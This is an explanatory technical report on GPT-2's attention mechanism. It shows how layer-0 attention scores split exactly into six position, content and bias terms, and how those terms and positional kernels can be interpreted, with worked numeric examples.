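# Splitting Attention Scores into Position and Content Terms in GPT-2

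## How does a GPT-2 attention head decide where to look?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, computes a probability for every possible next token. It is a transformer, a network whose layers each contain an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. Only the attention step passes information from one token to another. In each layer, several attention heads do this in parallel. For each token, each head independently computes what share of its attention to give that token and each earlier one.

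*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes four sizes of the model and calls only the largest GPT-2. Researchers who study the model's internals mostly use the smallest, GPT-2 small, which is what "GPT-2" means here. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and works with vectors of 768 numbers. The paper gave its size as 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million.

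### From token to attention weight

Take the word "sapiens", which GPT-2 splits into the two tokens " sap" and "iens", an example from Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. Suppose that "iens" stands at position 3 of a text, counting from zero, and " sap" just before it at position 2. The model looks up two vectors for "iens". One is its token embedding, from a table with 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. This vector is the same wherever "iens" occurs. The other is the position embedding for position 3, from a table with 1,024 rows, one for each place in the longest text GPT-2 can read. That vector is the same whatever token stands there. Training set the numbers in both tables. The model adds the two vectors, coordinate by coordinate:

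$$x_3 = e_{\text{iens}} + p_3$$

This sum is the starting value of the residual stream at position 3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. When the first layer, layer 0, reads the vector, no layer has added anything yet, so it holds only the token's identity and position.

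Before the heads read the vector, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. All of these operations except the division are the same for every input, so researchers usually fold them into the head's own matrices. The divisor depends on the token and the position together, so it changes from one vector to the next.

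Write $u_i$ for the vector at position $i$ after LayerNorm. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, both of size 768 by 64, and a bias for each. From every $u_i$ it computes two short vectors of 64 numbers:

$$q_i = u_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = u_i W_K + b_K$$

The head uses the query $q_i$ when the token at position $i$ looks at other tokens, and the key $k_i$ when another token may look at it. The attention score from "iens" to " sap" is the dot product $q_3 \cdot k_2$, which is the sum of the 64 products of matching coordinates. The head then divides the score by 8, the square root of 64. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with the number of coordinates, since a sum of 64 products of independent numbers with mean zero and unit variance has a standard deviation of 8.

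Next comes the causal mask, which removes every key that stands later in the text than the query. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next token, and a head that could see the next token would have made the exercise pointless. So "iens" at position 3 has four keys open to it, those at positions 0 to 3, its own included. Softmax turns the four scaled scores into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

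$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / 8)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / 8)}$$

The weights for each query are positive and sum to 1. The head uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The values determine what information moves but don't affect where the head looks in that layer.

Adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves its softmax attention weights unchanged, which matters throughout the rest of this report. For example, suppose a query has three keys with scores (already divided by 8) of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to every score gives 7, 6 and 5, whose exponentials are 1,096.6, 403.4 and 148.4, and the weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The addition multiplies every exponential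 by $e^5$, and this factor cancels when softmax divides each exponential by their sum.

So a query's attention weights depend only on the differences between its scores. Kamoda and colleagues therefore drop the key bias, because it adds the same amount, $q_i \cdot b_K$, to every score for a given query. Scores from different queries are also not comparable for this reason, a difficulty that Elhage and colleagues mention and leave open. In the example, a scaled score of 2 received two thirds of the attention. If the other scores were 7 and 6, it would receive about half a percent.

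### The query-key matrix

Leave the biases aside for a moment and substitute the definitions of query and key into the dot product. The score before division by 8 becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = u_i \, W_Q W_K^{\top} u_j^{\top} = u_i \, W_{QK} \, u_j^{\top}$$

The product $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. It is 768 by 768 and turns a pair of input vectors into a score.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, treated this product as a single object because they wanted to reverse-engineer transformers, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The usual equations mirror efficient code, but the form that is quickest to compute isn't always the easiest to understand, so they looked for other ways to write the same computation. Queries and keys affect the attention pattern only through their dot products with each other, so the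 whole pattern can be written in terms of the residual stream and $W_{QK}$ alone. Another reason to prefer the product is that applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys changes their coordinates but leaves $W_{QK}$ and every score unchanged, so the 64 separate coordinates of a query have no fixed meaning.

Nobody would run a model with the full matrix, which has 589,824 entries, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have 98,304 between them. The full matrix holds no more information than the two small ones, because it passes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions and so has rank at most 64. The algebra was not new either, as Elhage and colleagues said of their mathematical observations in general. It is also easy to rediscover. McCormick (2025), in the tutorial series *Patterns and Messages*, recounts arriving at the merged matrices independently, suspecting a big discovery, and then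 finding them in standard use among interpretability researchers.

The 2021 paper covers position in less detail. Its models had at most two layers and no feed-forward steps, and they received position information immediately before the query and key matrices, so none of it entered the residual stream. For models with ordinary position embeddings, such as GPT-2, the paper notes only that one would multiply the query-key matrix by those embeddings as well.

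### Absolute position and relative distance

Each position embedding in GPT-2 identifies only an absolute position, such as position 3. But relative distance is usually what matters in language. For example, " sap" comes one token before "iens" whether the pair is at positions 2 and 3 or at 802 and 803. GPT-2 receives no relative distances as input, so any head that prefers the previous token has to derive the distance from two absolute positions.

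*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) points out that attention gets information about token order only from the position embeddings and the causal mask. Without the position embeddings, "iens" would give " sap" the same weight in layer 0 regardless of the order of the earlier tokens.

Elhage and colleagues sketch how a query-key matrix can recover distance. Suppose that two coordinates of the position embedding trace a circle, so that position $i$ has the values $\cos \omega i$ and $\sin \omega i$. The dot product of two such pairs is

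$$\cos \omega i \cos \omega j + \sin \omega i \sin \omega j = \cos \omega (i - j)$$

and this depends on the distance $i-j$ alone. It is largest at distance zero, so a head with this matrix would favour the current token. If the matrix also turns the query's pair back by one step, the result is $\cos \omega (i - 1 - j)$, which peaks at $j = i-1$, the previous token. (It peaks again a full period further back, so $\omega$ has to be small or the head has to combine several frequencies.) The argument requires embeddings that are at least roughly sinusoidal. GPT-2 learned its position embeddings freely, and nothing in the architecture forces that shape on them.

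GPT-2's position embeddings carry information about order. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020), a simple classifier had to tell which of two positions came first from their embeddings. It made fewer errors with GPT-2's embeddings than with those of encoder models such as BERT or with fixed sinusoids. Order is less informative than distance, but the experimenters chose to test it after finding that linear regression could not predict distances well.

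There is also evidence that GPT-2 models do not rely on distance alone. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, added the same number to the position of every token in a sentence, so that a sentence might begin at position 100 with nothing before it. This shift keeps all distances the same, so it would not affect a model that used only distances. But GPT-2 became much worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and more than 70% of sentences got their best perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts a text) with no shift. The GPT-2 tested was apparently the medium version, since the paper compares it with a 350-million-parameter model of similar size. Part of the damage may come from unfamiliarity, since a text that starts at position 100 is unlike anything in ordinary training.

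### Place or identity?

Suppose a head gives 80% of the attention of "iens" to " sap". It may do so because " sap" is the previous token, or because " sap" and "iens" belong together, in which case it would also have found " sap" several places further back. We can't tell which from an attention map, the table of all the weights a head assigns in one text, because each position in the text holds exactly one token. "The key at position 2" and "the key for the token sap" are therefore the same key, with one weight between them.

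With many texts the two come apart, since position 2 holds a different token each time. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, made a measurement out of this in the year GPT-2 appeared. They ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, averaged each head's weight for every pair of positions, and asked how far the weights in individual sentences strayed from that average:

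$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar\alpha_{ij}|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the sentences and $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A head with the same pattern in every sentence scores 0. A head that splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two positions in one sentence, and 0.2 to 0.8 in another, scores 0.3. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, to have enough data at each position. They also excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average, apparently by default when no other token was relevant to the head.

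Many of the heads with low variability are in the early layers. Layer 4, head 11 (L4H11, counting layers and heads from zero), which attends to the previous token, had the lowest variability score of all, 0.004. Vig and Belinkov also measured how often each head links words that stand in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. L4H11 scored highest of all 144 heads, at 0.42, although they had expected position-driven heads to do badly. It scored so high because adjacent tokens in their corpus have a 42% chance of being grammatically related. Someone who looked only at the attention maps and the grammar score could have mistaken L4H11 for a syntax head.

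The variability measure is useful for sorting heads by behaviour, but it is a poor guide to mechanism, because quite different computations can produce the same steady pattern. One of the layer 0 heads that Vig and Belinkov class as position-focused attends mainly to the current token. Its query-key matrix might favour keys whose position embedding matches the query's, or it might favour keys whose token embedding matches. Few words repeat within ten tokens of ordinary prose, so the only token match is usually the current token itself, and both designs would give nearly the same map and the same low variability. Another of their layer 0 examples spreads its attention roughly evenly over the preceding tokens. This pattern is also steady, but a head that used neither position nor token identity would produce it too. L4H11 reads a residual stream that four layers have already written to, and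 its variability of 0.004 also does not show whether it uses the original position embeddings or something those layers made from them.

Later work has made the test more precise but has not fully removed the difficulty. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) shuffle the contents of the earlier positions. A head acts positionally if its scores stay at the same positions, and symbolically if they move with the contents. They prove that a head can do both at once only if its attention is uniform, which settles the even-spread case. Their experiments used newer models (Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3) that encode position by rotating queries and keys. In GPT-2, the position embedding is already part of the vector that a head reads, so moving that vector would also move its position. A follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic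 Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), summarizes the earlier result as positional heads in early layers and symbolic heads in deeper layers, which fits what Vig and Belinkov saw in GPT-2's early layers.

*Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (November 2026) revisited GPT-2, also examined two Qwen models, and sorted their attention maps by geometric shape over 20 passages. Heads that concentrate their attention on the first position kept the same shape label in 96 to 99% of passages, compared with 64 to 74% for other heads. A stable shape, like low variability, describes the output of softmax. Elhage and colleagues said the largest difference between their work and earlier studies of attention heads was that the earlier studies described attention patterns, while they wanted to explain the mechanism behind them. For GPT-2's first layer, the published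 weights contain every part of that mechanism, and because the attention score is a product of two sums, it can be multiplied out into separate terms.

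## How is a score split into terms, and is the split exact?

An attention score expands into four terms, as $(a+b)(c+d)$ does, because the query and the key each start from a token embedding plus a position embedding. This split goes back at least to *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020), which used it to argue that words and positions are too different to share query and key matrices, and proposed a model with separate ones. The four terms leave out GPT-2's LayerNorm and biases. Kamoda and colleagues included both, and the derivation below follows theirs.

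### Folding in LayerNorm

Written as one formula, LayerNorm turns a vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\, C \,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma) + \beta$$

Here $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, $\gamma$ holds the learned weights and $\beta$ the learned bias. Call the divisor $\sigma(x)$ the scale of $x$. It is the standard deviation, with a tiny constant added under the square root to prevent division by zero. Putting this into the definition of a query gives

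$$q = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)} \underbrace{\left[C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_Q\right]}_{\text{new } W_Q} + \underbrace{\left[\beta W_Q + b_Q\right]}_{\text{new } b_Q}$$

Neither bracket depends on the text, and keys work the same way. From here on, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $b_Q$, $b_K$ and $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ mean these folded versions. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of whatever token stands at position $i$, and $\sigma_i$ for the scale of $e_i + p_i$. Then, in layer 0,

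$$q_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i} W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = \frac{e_j + p_j}{\sigma_j} W_K + b_K$$

Elhage and colleagues ignored LayerNorm in their own analysis, remarking that it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

### The key bias drops out

Leave the embeddings together for a moment, as $x_i = e_i + p_i$, and multiply the query by the key:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sigma_j} + \frac{x_i W_Q\, b_K^\top}{\sigma_i} + b_Q b_K^\top$$

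The last two products don't depend on $j$. They add up to $q_i \cdot b_K$, the constant that doesn't affect the softmax, so we can drop both. We keep the query bias because its product with the key varies from key to key.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that key biases are superfluous, then tested this by replacing the key biases of two trained models, RoBERTa and BART, with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. On 100 sentences, no coordinate of the models' final vectors changed by more than 0.0001, which they attributed to rounding. Doing the same to the query biases changed some coordinates by up to 100. In a sentiment test, random key biases left RoBERTa-large's accuracy at 96.4%, while random query biases cut it to 70.1%. They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch three times with key biases and three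 times without, and the average test loss was 2.9251 with them and 2.9250 without. By the parameter count in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), GPT-2 has 768 of these superfluous parameters in each layer, or 9,216 in the whole model.

After folding, the query and key biases both include LayerNorm's bias $\beta$. On the key side, it drops out with the rest of $b_K$, but on the query side it remains. A head trained without a query bias would therefore still have one after folding if its LayerNorm had a $\beta$.

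### The six terms

Now put $e + p$ back in place of $x$. The product with $W_{QK}$ becomes four terms and the product with the query bias becomes two:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} = {} & \frac{p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{p_i W_{QK}\, e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{e_i W_{QK}\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{e_i W_{QK}\, e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} \\
& + \frac{b_Q W_K^\top p_j^\top}{\sigma_j} + \frac{b_Q W_K^\top e_j^\top}{\sigma_j}
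\end{aligned}
$$

This is the score before division by 8, minus the part that doesn't affect the softmax output. The table lists the terms in the order of the formula for the earlier example, in which "iens" at position 3 attends to " sap" at position 2.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| position-to-position | how strongly a query at position 3 favours a key at position 2, whatever the tokens |
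| position-to-content | how strongly a query at position 3 favours " sap", wherever " sap" stands |
| content-to-position | how strongly "iens" favours a key at position 2, whatever token stands there |
| content-to-content | how strongly "iens" favours " sap", wherever the two stand |
| bias-to-position | how strongly the head favours position 2, whatever token is looking and from where |
| bias-to-content | how strongly the head favours " sap", whatever token is looking and from where |

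There are six terms because the query has three parts (position, content and bias) and the key has two that matter. Kamoda and colleagues call the four terms with $W_{QK}$ comparison terms, since they compare a query with a key, and they call the two bias terms self-assertion terms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* treats the two bias terms as a single quantity, the "source-agnostic shift".

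Other counts are possible. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) treats LayerNorm's $\beta$ as a third part of both query and key, which gives nine terms before counting the head's own biases. The three terms with $\beta$ on the key side are the same for every key, so they also cancel in the softmax, and the other six correspond to the six above.

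### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates instead of 768. (Real LayerNorm would be useless here. Once it has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, only $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ can come out, so the example just assumes values for the scales.) Let the folded matrices be

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_Q W_K^\top = (-1,\, 1)$$

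so that the score multiplies matching coordinates and counts the second pair twice. The query is "iens" at position 3, with token embedding $(3,-1)$, position embedding $(1,1)$ and scale 2. It can look at " sap" at position 2, with token embedding $(4,1)$ and position embedding $(0,1)$, or at " the" at position 1, with token embedding $(2,0)$ and position embedding $(-2,1)$. Both keys have scale 1.

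The position-to-position term for " sap" is $(1 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1)/2 = 1$. The content-to-content term is $(3 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot (-1) \cdot 1)/2 = 5$. The others follow in the same way:

| Term | " sap" | " the" |
|---|---|---|
| position-to-position | 1 | 0 |
| position-to-content | 3 | 1 |
| content-to-position | −1 | −4 |
| content-to-content | 5 | 3 |
| bias-to-position | 1 | 3 |
| bias-to-content | −3 | −2 |
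| Sum | 6 | 1 |

We can check the sums by computing the scores without the split. The query's embeddings add up to $(4,0)$. Dividing by the scale gives $(2,0)$, the matrix leaves that unchanged, and adding the bias gives $(1,1)$. The keys' embeddings add up to $(4,2)$ and $(0,1)$, and their dot products with $(1,1)$ are 6 and 1.

### What "exact" means here

For any given text, the six terms add up exactly to the score. This holds even with LayerNorm, because the model computes one scale per position and divides both the token part and the position part by it. Yamamoto and colleagues still call their LayerNorm version approximate, which is reasonable because the scale in every term depends on the token and the position together, so the terms' labels are not exact.

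Suppose the token at position 2 in the example is replaced by one whose embedding is large enough to give the key a scale of 2. The position-to-position term falls from 1 to 0.5 even though neither position has changed, so this term depends on the tokens as well as the positions.

The query's scale $\sigma_i$ is the same for every key, so it can't change which key scores highest on a comparison term. It does change the size of the four comparison terms relative to the two bias terms, which are not divided by $\sigma_i$. The key's scale $\sigma_j$ differs from key to key, so it can change the order of the keys.

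Apart from the tiny constant, the square of a scale is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \mathrm{Var}(e_j) + \mathrm{Var}(p_j) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_j, p_j)$$

where variance and covariance run over the 768 coordinates. If the covariance were zero and both variances were constant, every scale would be the same number and the labels would be strictly true. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, prove a general version of this. When normalisation comes before the attention head, two kinds of information stay separate only if their vectors are at right angles and each kind has a fixed length. Otherwise they interfere through the common divisor.

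GPT-2 meets about half of that condition. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average size of the covariance is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding, so the two kinds of vector are nearly at right angles. The variance of the position embeddings is also nearly constant, except at the first and last positions, but the variance of the token embeddings is not, and tends to be higher for rare tokens (rank correlation with frequency −0.63). A rare word as a key therefore tends to have smaller position terms than a common word in the same place. To plot a position term without choosing a text, Kamoda and colleagues average the key's scale over the whole vocabulary, and also plot the curves for the smallest and largest scales. An approximation in *positional kernels of attention heads* that removes the coupling from the keys typically shifts only about 5% of the attention,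 which suggests the problem is modest in practice.

### Moving a constant between the two tables

The labels have another weakness, which would remain even if all the scales were equal. Pick any vector $c$, subtract it from all 1,024 position embeddings and add it to all 50,257 token embeddings:

$$p_i \to p_i - c, \qquad e_i \to e_i + c$$

Every sum $e_i + p_i$ stays the same, so every scale and every layer's output does too. GPT-2 reuses its token embeddings at the end to score each candidate for the next token. The change adds the same amount to every candidate's score, which doesn't change the output of the final softmax. The altered model therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the original, but its six terms are different.

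Moving a constant vector from one embedding table to the other is also the only way to change the tables while keeping the sum the same for every token at every position. The change in each token embedding must cancel the change in every position embedding, so all token embeddings change by the same vector and all position embeddings change by its negative.

The damage depends on which side of the score we look at. Take the key side first and add up the three terms that end in position. Their sum is $q_i W_K^\top p_j^\top / \sigma_j$, with the query whole. The move changes it by

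$$-\frac{q_i W_K^\top c^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

and changes the three terms that end in content by the opposite amount. If we hold the keys' scales fixed at one value, this is the same number for every key: a constant added to the query's whole row of position terms and taken off again in its content terms. Differences between keys are unaffected. (With real scales the number varies somewhat from key to key.)

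Constants of this kind matter only if we treat the zero point of a row as meaningful. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes them by subtracting each query's mean score, so every row sums to zero. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* instead sets the smallest value of the bias shift in each text to zero.

Moving $c$ from the query's position vector to its content vector transfers $c\,W_{QK}\,p_j^\top/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$ from the position-to-position term to the content-to-position term. It also transfers $c\,W_{QK}\,e_j^\top/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$ from the position-to-content term to the content-to-content term. Both amounts depend on the key, so they can change which key scores highest in a term.

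In the two-dimensional example, let $c = (2,0)$. The scores are still 6 for " sap" and 1 for " the". The move changes the position-to-position term from 1 to 2 for " sap" and from 0 to 3 for " the", so the term is now larger for " the". The content-to-position term offsets this by increasing its lead for " sap" from 3 to 5. The sum of all three terms that end in position is 2 higher for " sap" than for " the", both before and after the move.

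The ambiguity also affects experiments that delete terms. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a small image model without LayerNorm to tell whether one object is to the left or right of another, then removed one term at a time. Removing content-to-position lowered accuracy from 82% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%, while removing position-to-position or bias-to-position lowered it by one point each. However, the model's answer depends only on the attention of a class token that is always at the first position. Because its token embedding and that position's embedding always occur together, moving any vector from one to the other would leave the model unchanged but shift some of the effect from content-to-position to position-to-position. The more robust result is that removing all three terms together lowered accuracy to 50%.

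### Taking out the mean

Statisticians have met this problem in other models that add up separate effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that effects can move between the terms of such a model without changing its predictions, and that interpretations before and after fixing a convention can contradict each other. The usual convention for single-variable effects, as described in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024), is to subtract each effect's mean, so that the effect averages zero, and add that mean to the intercept.

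For GPT-2 this means averaging each table. Let $\bar e$ be the average token embedding and $\bar p$ the average position embedding, and write

$$e_i + p_i = \underbrace{(\bar e + \bar p)}_{m} + (e_i - \bar e) + (p_i - \bar p)$$

Moving a constant $c$ between the tables changes $\bar p$ by the same amount as every $p_i$, so $p_i - \bar p$ doesn't change. $e_i - \bar e$ and $m$ don't change either. If the average position embedding in the example is $(0,1)$, the centred embedding of position 3 is $(1,1) - (0,1) = (1,0)$. After the move, it is still $(-1,1) - (-2,1) = (1,0)$. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly splits each positional vector into a mean and an offset from it.

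The mean $m$ needs its own term because it still affects the score. On the query side it contributes $m W_{QK}/\sigma_i$, which, like a query bias, favours some keys over others in the same way for every query, up to the query's scale. Menary and colleagues leave biases out of their formulas partly because a constant direction in the input can reproduce them. With the scales fixed, one can therefore add the mean's contribution to the query bias. On the key side the mean adds the same amount to every score in a row, which cancels in the softmax, so the number of terms returns to six.

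Centring still requires choosing which average to subtract. An equal average over the vocabulary gives a rare token as much weight as " the", whereas an average over running text gives common tokens most of the weight. The same choice arises for positions if most texts are much shorter than 1,024 tokens, because later positions then occur less often. Each choice gives a different $m$ and slightly different terms, which is why Lengerich and colleagues insist on specifying the data distribution before interpreting a model's parameters.

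Kamoda and colleagues do not centre their embeddings, so some of their terms can be interpreted more reliably than others. Within one query's row, and with the scales fixed, moving a constant between the position and content embeddings shifts bias-to-position equally for all keys, so the differences in this term between positions are real properties of the head. The same holds for bias-to-content. The four comparison terms are less reliable because each contains some amount that could equally well have ended up in another after training.

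## How is a table of terms read?

GPT-2's weights are public, so anyone can compute the six terms of a layer 0 head for every token and position without running the model on a text. The results fill six tables per head. Each row is a query, each column is a key, and each entry is the amount that the pair adds to the attention score before division by 8.

| Term | Rows | Columns | Entries per head |
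|---|---|---|---|
| position-to-position | 1,024 positions | 1,024 positions | 1.05 million |
| position-to-content | 1,024 positions | 50,257 tokens | 51.5 million |
| content-to-position | 50,257 tokens | 1,024 positions | 51.5 million |
| content-to-content | 50,257 tokens | 50,257 tokens | 2.5 billion |
| bias-to-position | one | 1,024 positions | 1,024 |
| bias-to-content | one | 50,257 tokens | 50,257 |

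The bias tables have one row because the query bias is the same for every query. All six tables need fixed values for the LayerNorm scales, such as averages.

The position-to-position table fits on a screen, but the content-to-content table would take about 10 gigabytes per head, so Kamoda and colleagues plot it for a random sample of tokens. A sample can show a general pattern, such as a bright diagonal, which means that a token scores higher with copies of itself than with other tokens. But a sample of 100 tokens has only about a 1 in 250,000 chance of including a particular pair, such as " sap" and "iens". To find the partners of "iens", Kamoda and colleagues compute its entire row and sort the 50,257 entries.

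### Reading along a row

Entries have to be divided by 8 before they can be related to attention weights. After the division, a difference of 1 between two keys' entries multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e$, or 2.72. In an undivided table, the same effect takes a difference of 8, and a difference of about 5.5 doubles the ratio. Kamoda and colleagues plot their terms undivided and divide only when they apply softmax, so their plots make the effects on attention look larger than they are.

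The causal mask stops a query from attending to later keys. In the position-to-position table, the entries above the diagonal are for later keys, so almost half the table never takes effect. In the other two tables with positions as columns, the columns that apply depend on the query's position. For a query at position 200, only columns 0 to 200 apply.

The causal mask can change what a curve means. Suppose that bias-to-position rises steadily from left to right. The full curve favours the end of a long text, but each query can attend only to positions up to its own, where the most recent tokens have the highest values. As Kamoda and colleagues point out, such a head favours nearby tokens, even though this term contains no information about the query's position.

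Values are only comparable within a row, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax output. Heatmaps usually use one colour scale for the whole table, so a row of uniformly high values looks like strong attention even though it has no effect. Subtracting each row's mean, as Lee does with whole scores, removes these bright rows. Bright columns remain, and they mark keys with above-average values for every query.

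Comparing heads takes more care. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a study of a small four-layer language model, standardises its tables by subtracting each head's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The stated reason is that each head has its own softmax, so differences in average and scale are irrelevant. Adding a constant to every score in a row does leave the attention unchanged, but changing the scale alters it. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top key 67% of the attention, and doubling them raises its share to 87%. Standardised tables therefore show which entries stand out within a head, but not how concentrated the head's attention is.

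The important property of a row is therefore its spread over the keys that a query is compared with in real text, which can be very different from its spread over all columns. Most of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are rare, while ordinary prose consists largely of common ones. A content row that varies widely among rare tokens but hardly at all among common ones will look important in a random sample of the vocabulary, yet have little effect on attention in most text.

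### The pattern as a product

The terms add up in the score, but softmax exponentiates the score, and the exponential of a sum is a product. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, let $s^{\text{pos}}_{ij}$ be the sum of the three terms that end in position, and $s^{\text{con}}_{ij}$ the sum of the three that end in content, both divided by 8. Then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s^{\text{pos}}_{ij})\,\exp(s^{\text{con}}_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s^{\text{pos}}_{im})\,\exp(s^{\text{con}}_{im})}$$

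Dividing the top and bottom by $\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s^{\text{pos}}_{im})$ turns the position part into a pattern of its own:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\kappa_{ij}\, f_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} \kappa_{im}\, f_{im}}, \qquad \kappa_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s^{\text{pos}}_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s^{\text{pos}}_{im})}, \qquad f_{ij} = \exp(s^{\text{con}}_{ij})$$

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, calls $\kappa$ the positional kernel. It is the attention pattern that the head would show if all tokens had the same content. The content factor $f$ raises or lowers each key's share of the kernel, and the division makes the weights sum to 1 again. (Gibson notes that Singh, in a 2023 paper, uses "positional kernel" for the position scores before softmax.)

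The kernel uses the whole query, including its token and the query bias. One advantage is that, with the scales fixed, moving a constant between the two embedding tables leaves the kernel unchanged. The drawback is that each query token has its own kernel, although Gibson found that the choice of token matters little in layer 0.

For one text, the product form is exact, but the kernel depends on the text's tokens because each key's scale depends on its token. The length of the summed embedding sets the scale, and at a given position this length varies by about 20% either way from token to token. Gibson therefore uses an approximation. The content part uses the scale that the key's token would have at the query's position, and the position part uses the scale for a token embedding of medium length.

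A 20% error in the scale distorts a large term more than a small one, so Gibson subtracts the query's own position embedding from the position part of every key and adds it to the content part. This again moves a constant between position and content. It makes the position part zero at the query itself and small nearby, and most layer 0 heads place the majority of their attention within the previous 50 tokens. Gibson measured this approximation on 100 texts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that it typically shifts only about 5% of the attention.

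### An example with four keys

The numbers in this example are invented. A query at position 3 can attend to four keys, the last of which is its own. All terms are already divided by 8.

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position terms | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Content terms | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Score | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights from position alone (the kernel) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
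| Weights from content alone | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Content factor | 54.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Full attention weights | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the kernel by the content factor gives 1.75, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. These add up to 2.16, and dividing each by that total gives the last row.

A large content factor can almost completely outweigh the kernel. Based on the position tables alone, key 3 would receive 64% of the attention, but it receives 4%. The full pattern also isn't an average of the two separate patterns, which would give key 0 about half of the attention instead of 81%.

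For any pair of keys, though, the differences between their terms still add up exactly to the logarithm of the ratio between their attention weights. Key 0's position term is 3 lower than key 3's, and its content term is 6 higher. Its total is therefore 3 higher, so it receives $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as key 3.

### Measuring what a term contributes

Most rows have hundreds of keys, so a comparison of single pairs soon becomes unmanageable. Kamoda and colleagues instead remove one term from the scores, apply softmax again, and measure how far the new pattern is from the full one. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

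$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

Here $P$ is the pattern without the term and $Q$ is the full pattern. The result is zero if removing the term doesn't change the pattern, and it is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

In the four-key example, removing the content terms leaves the kernel, which is 1.93 nats from the full pattern. Removing the position terms leaves the pattern from content alone, which is 0.11 nats from the full pattern. By this measure, content contributes about 17 times as much as position, although the range of its terms is only twice as wide (6 versus 3).

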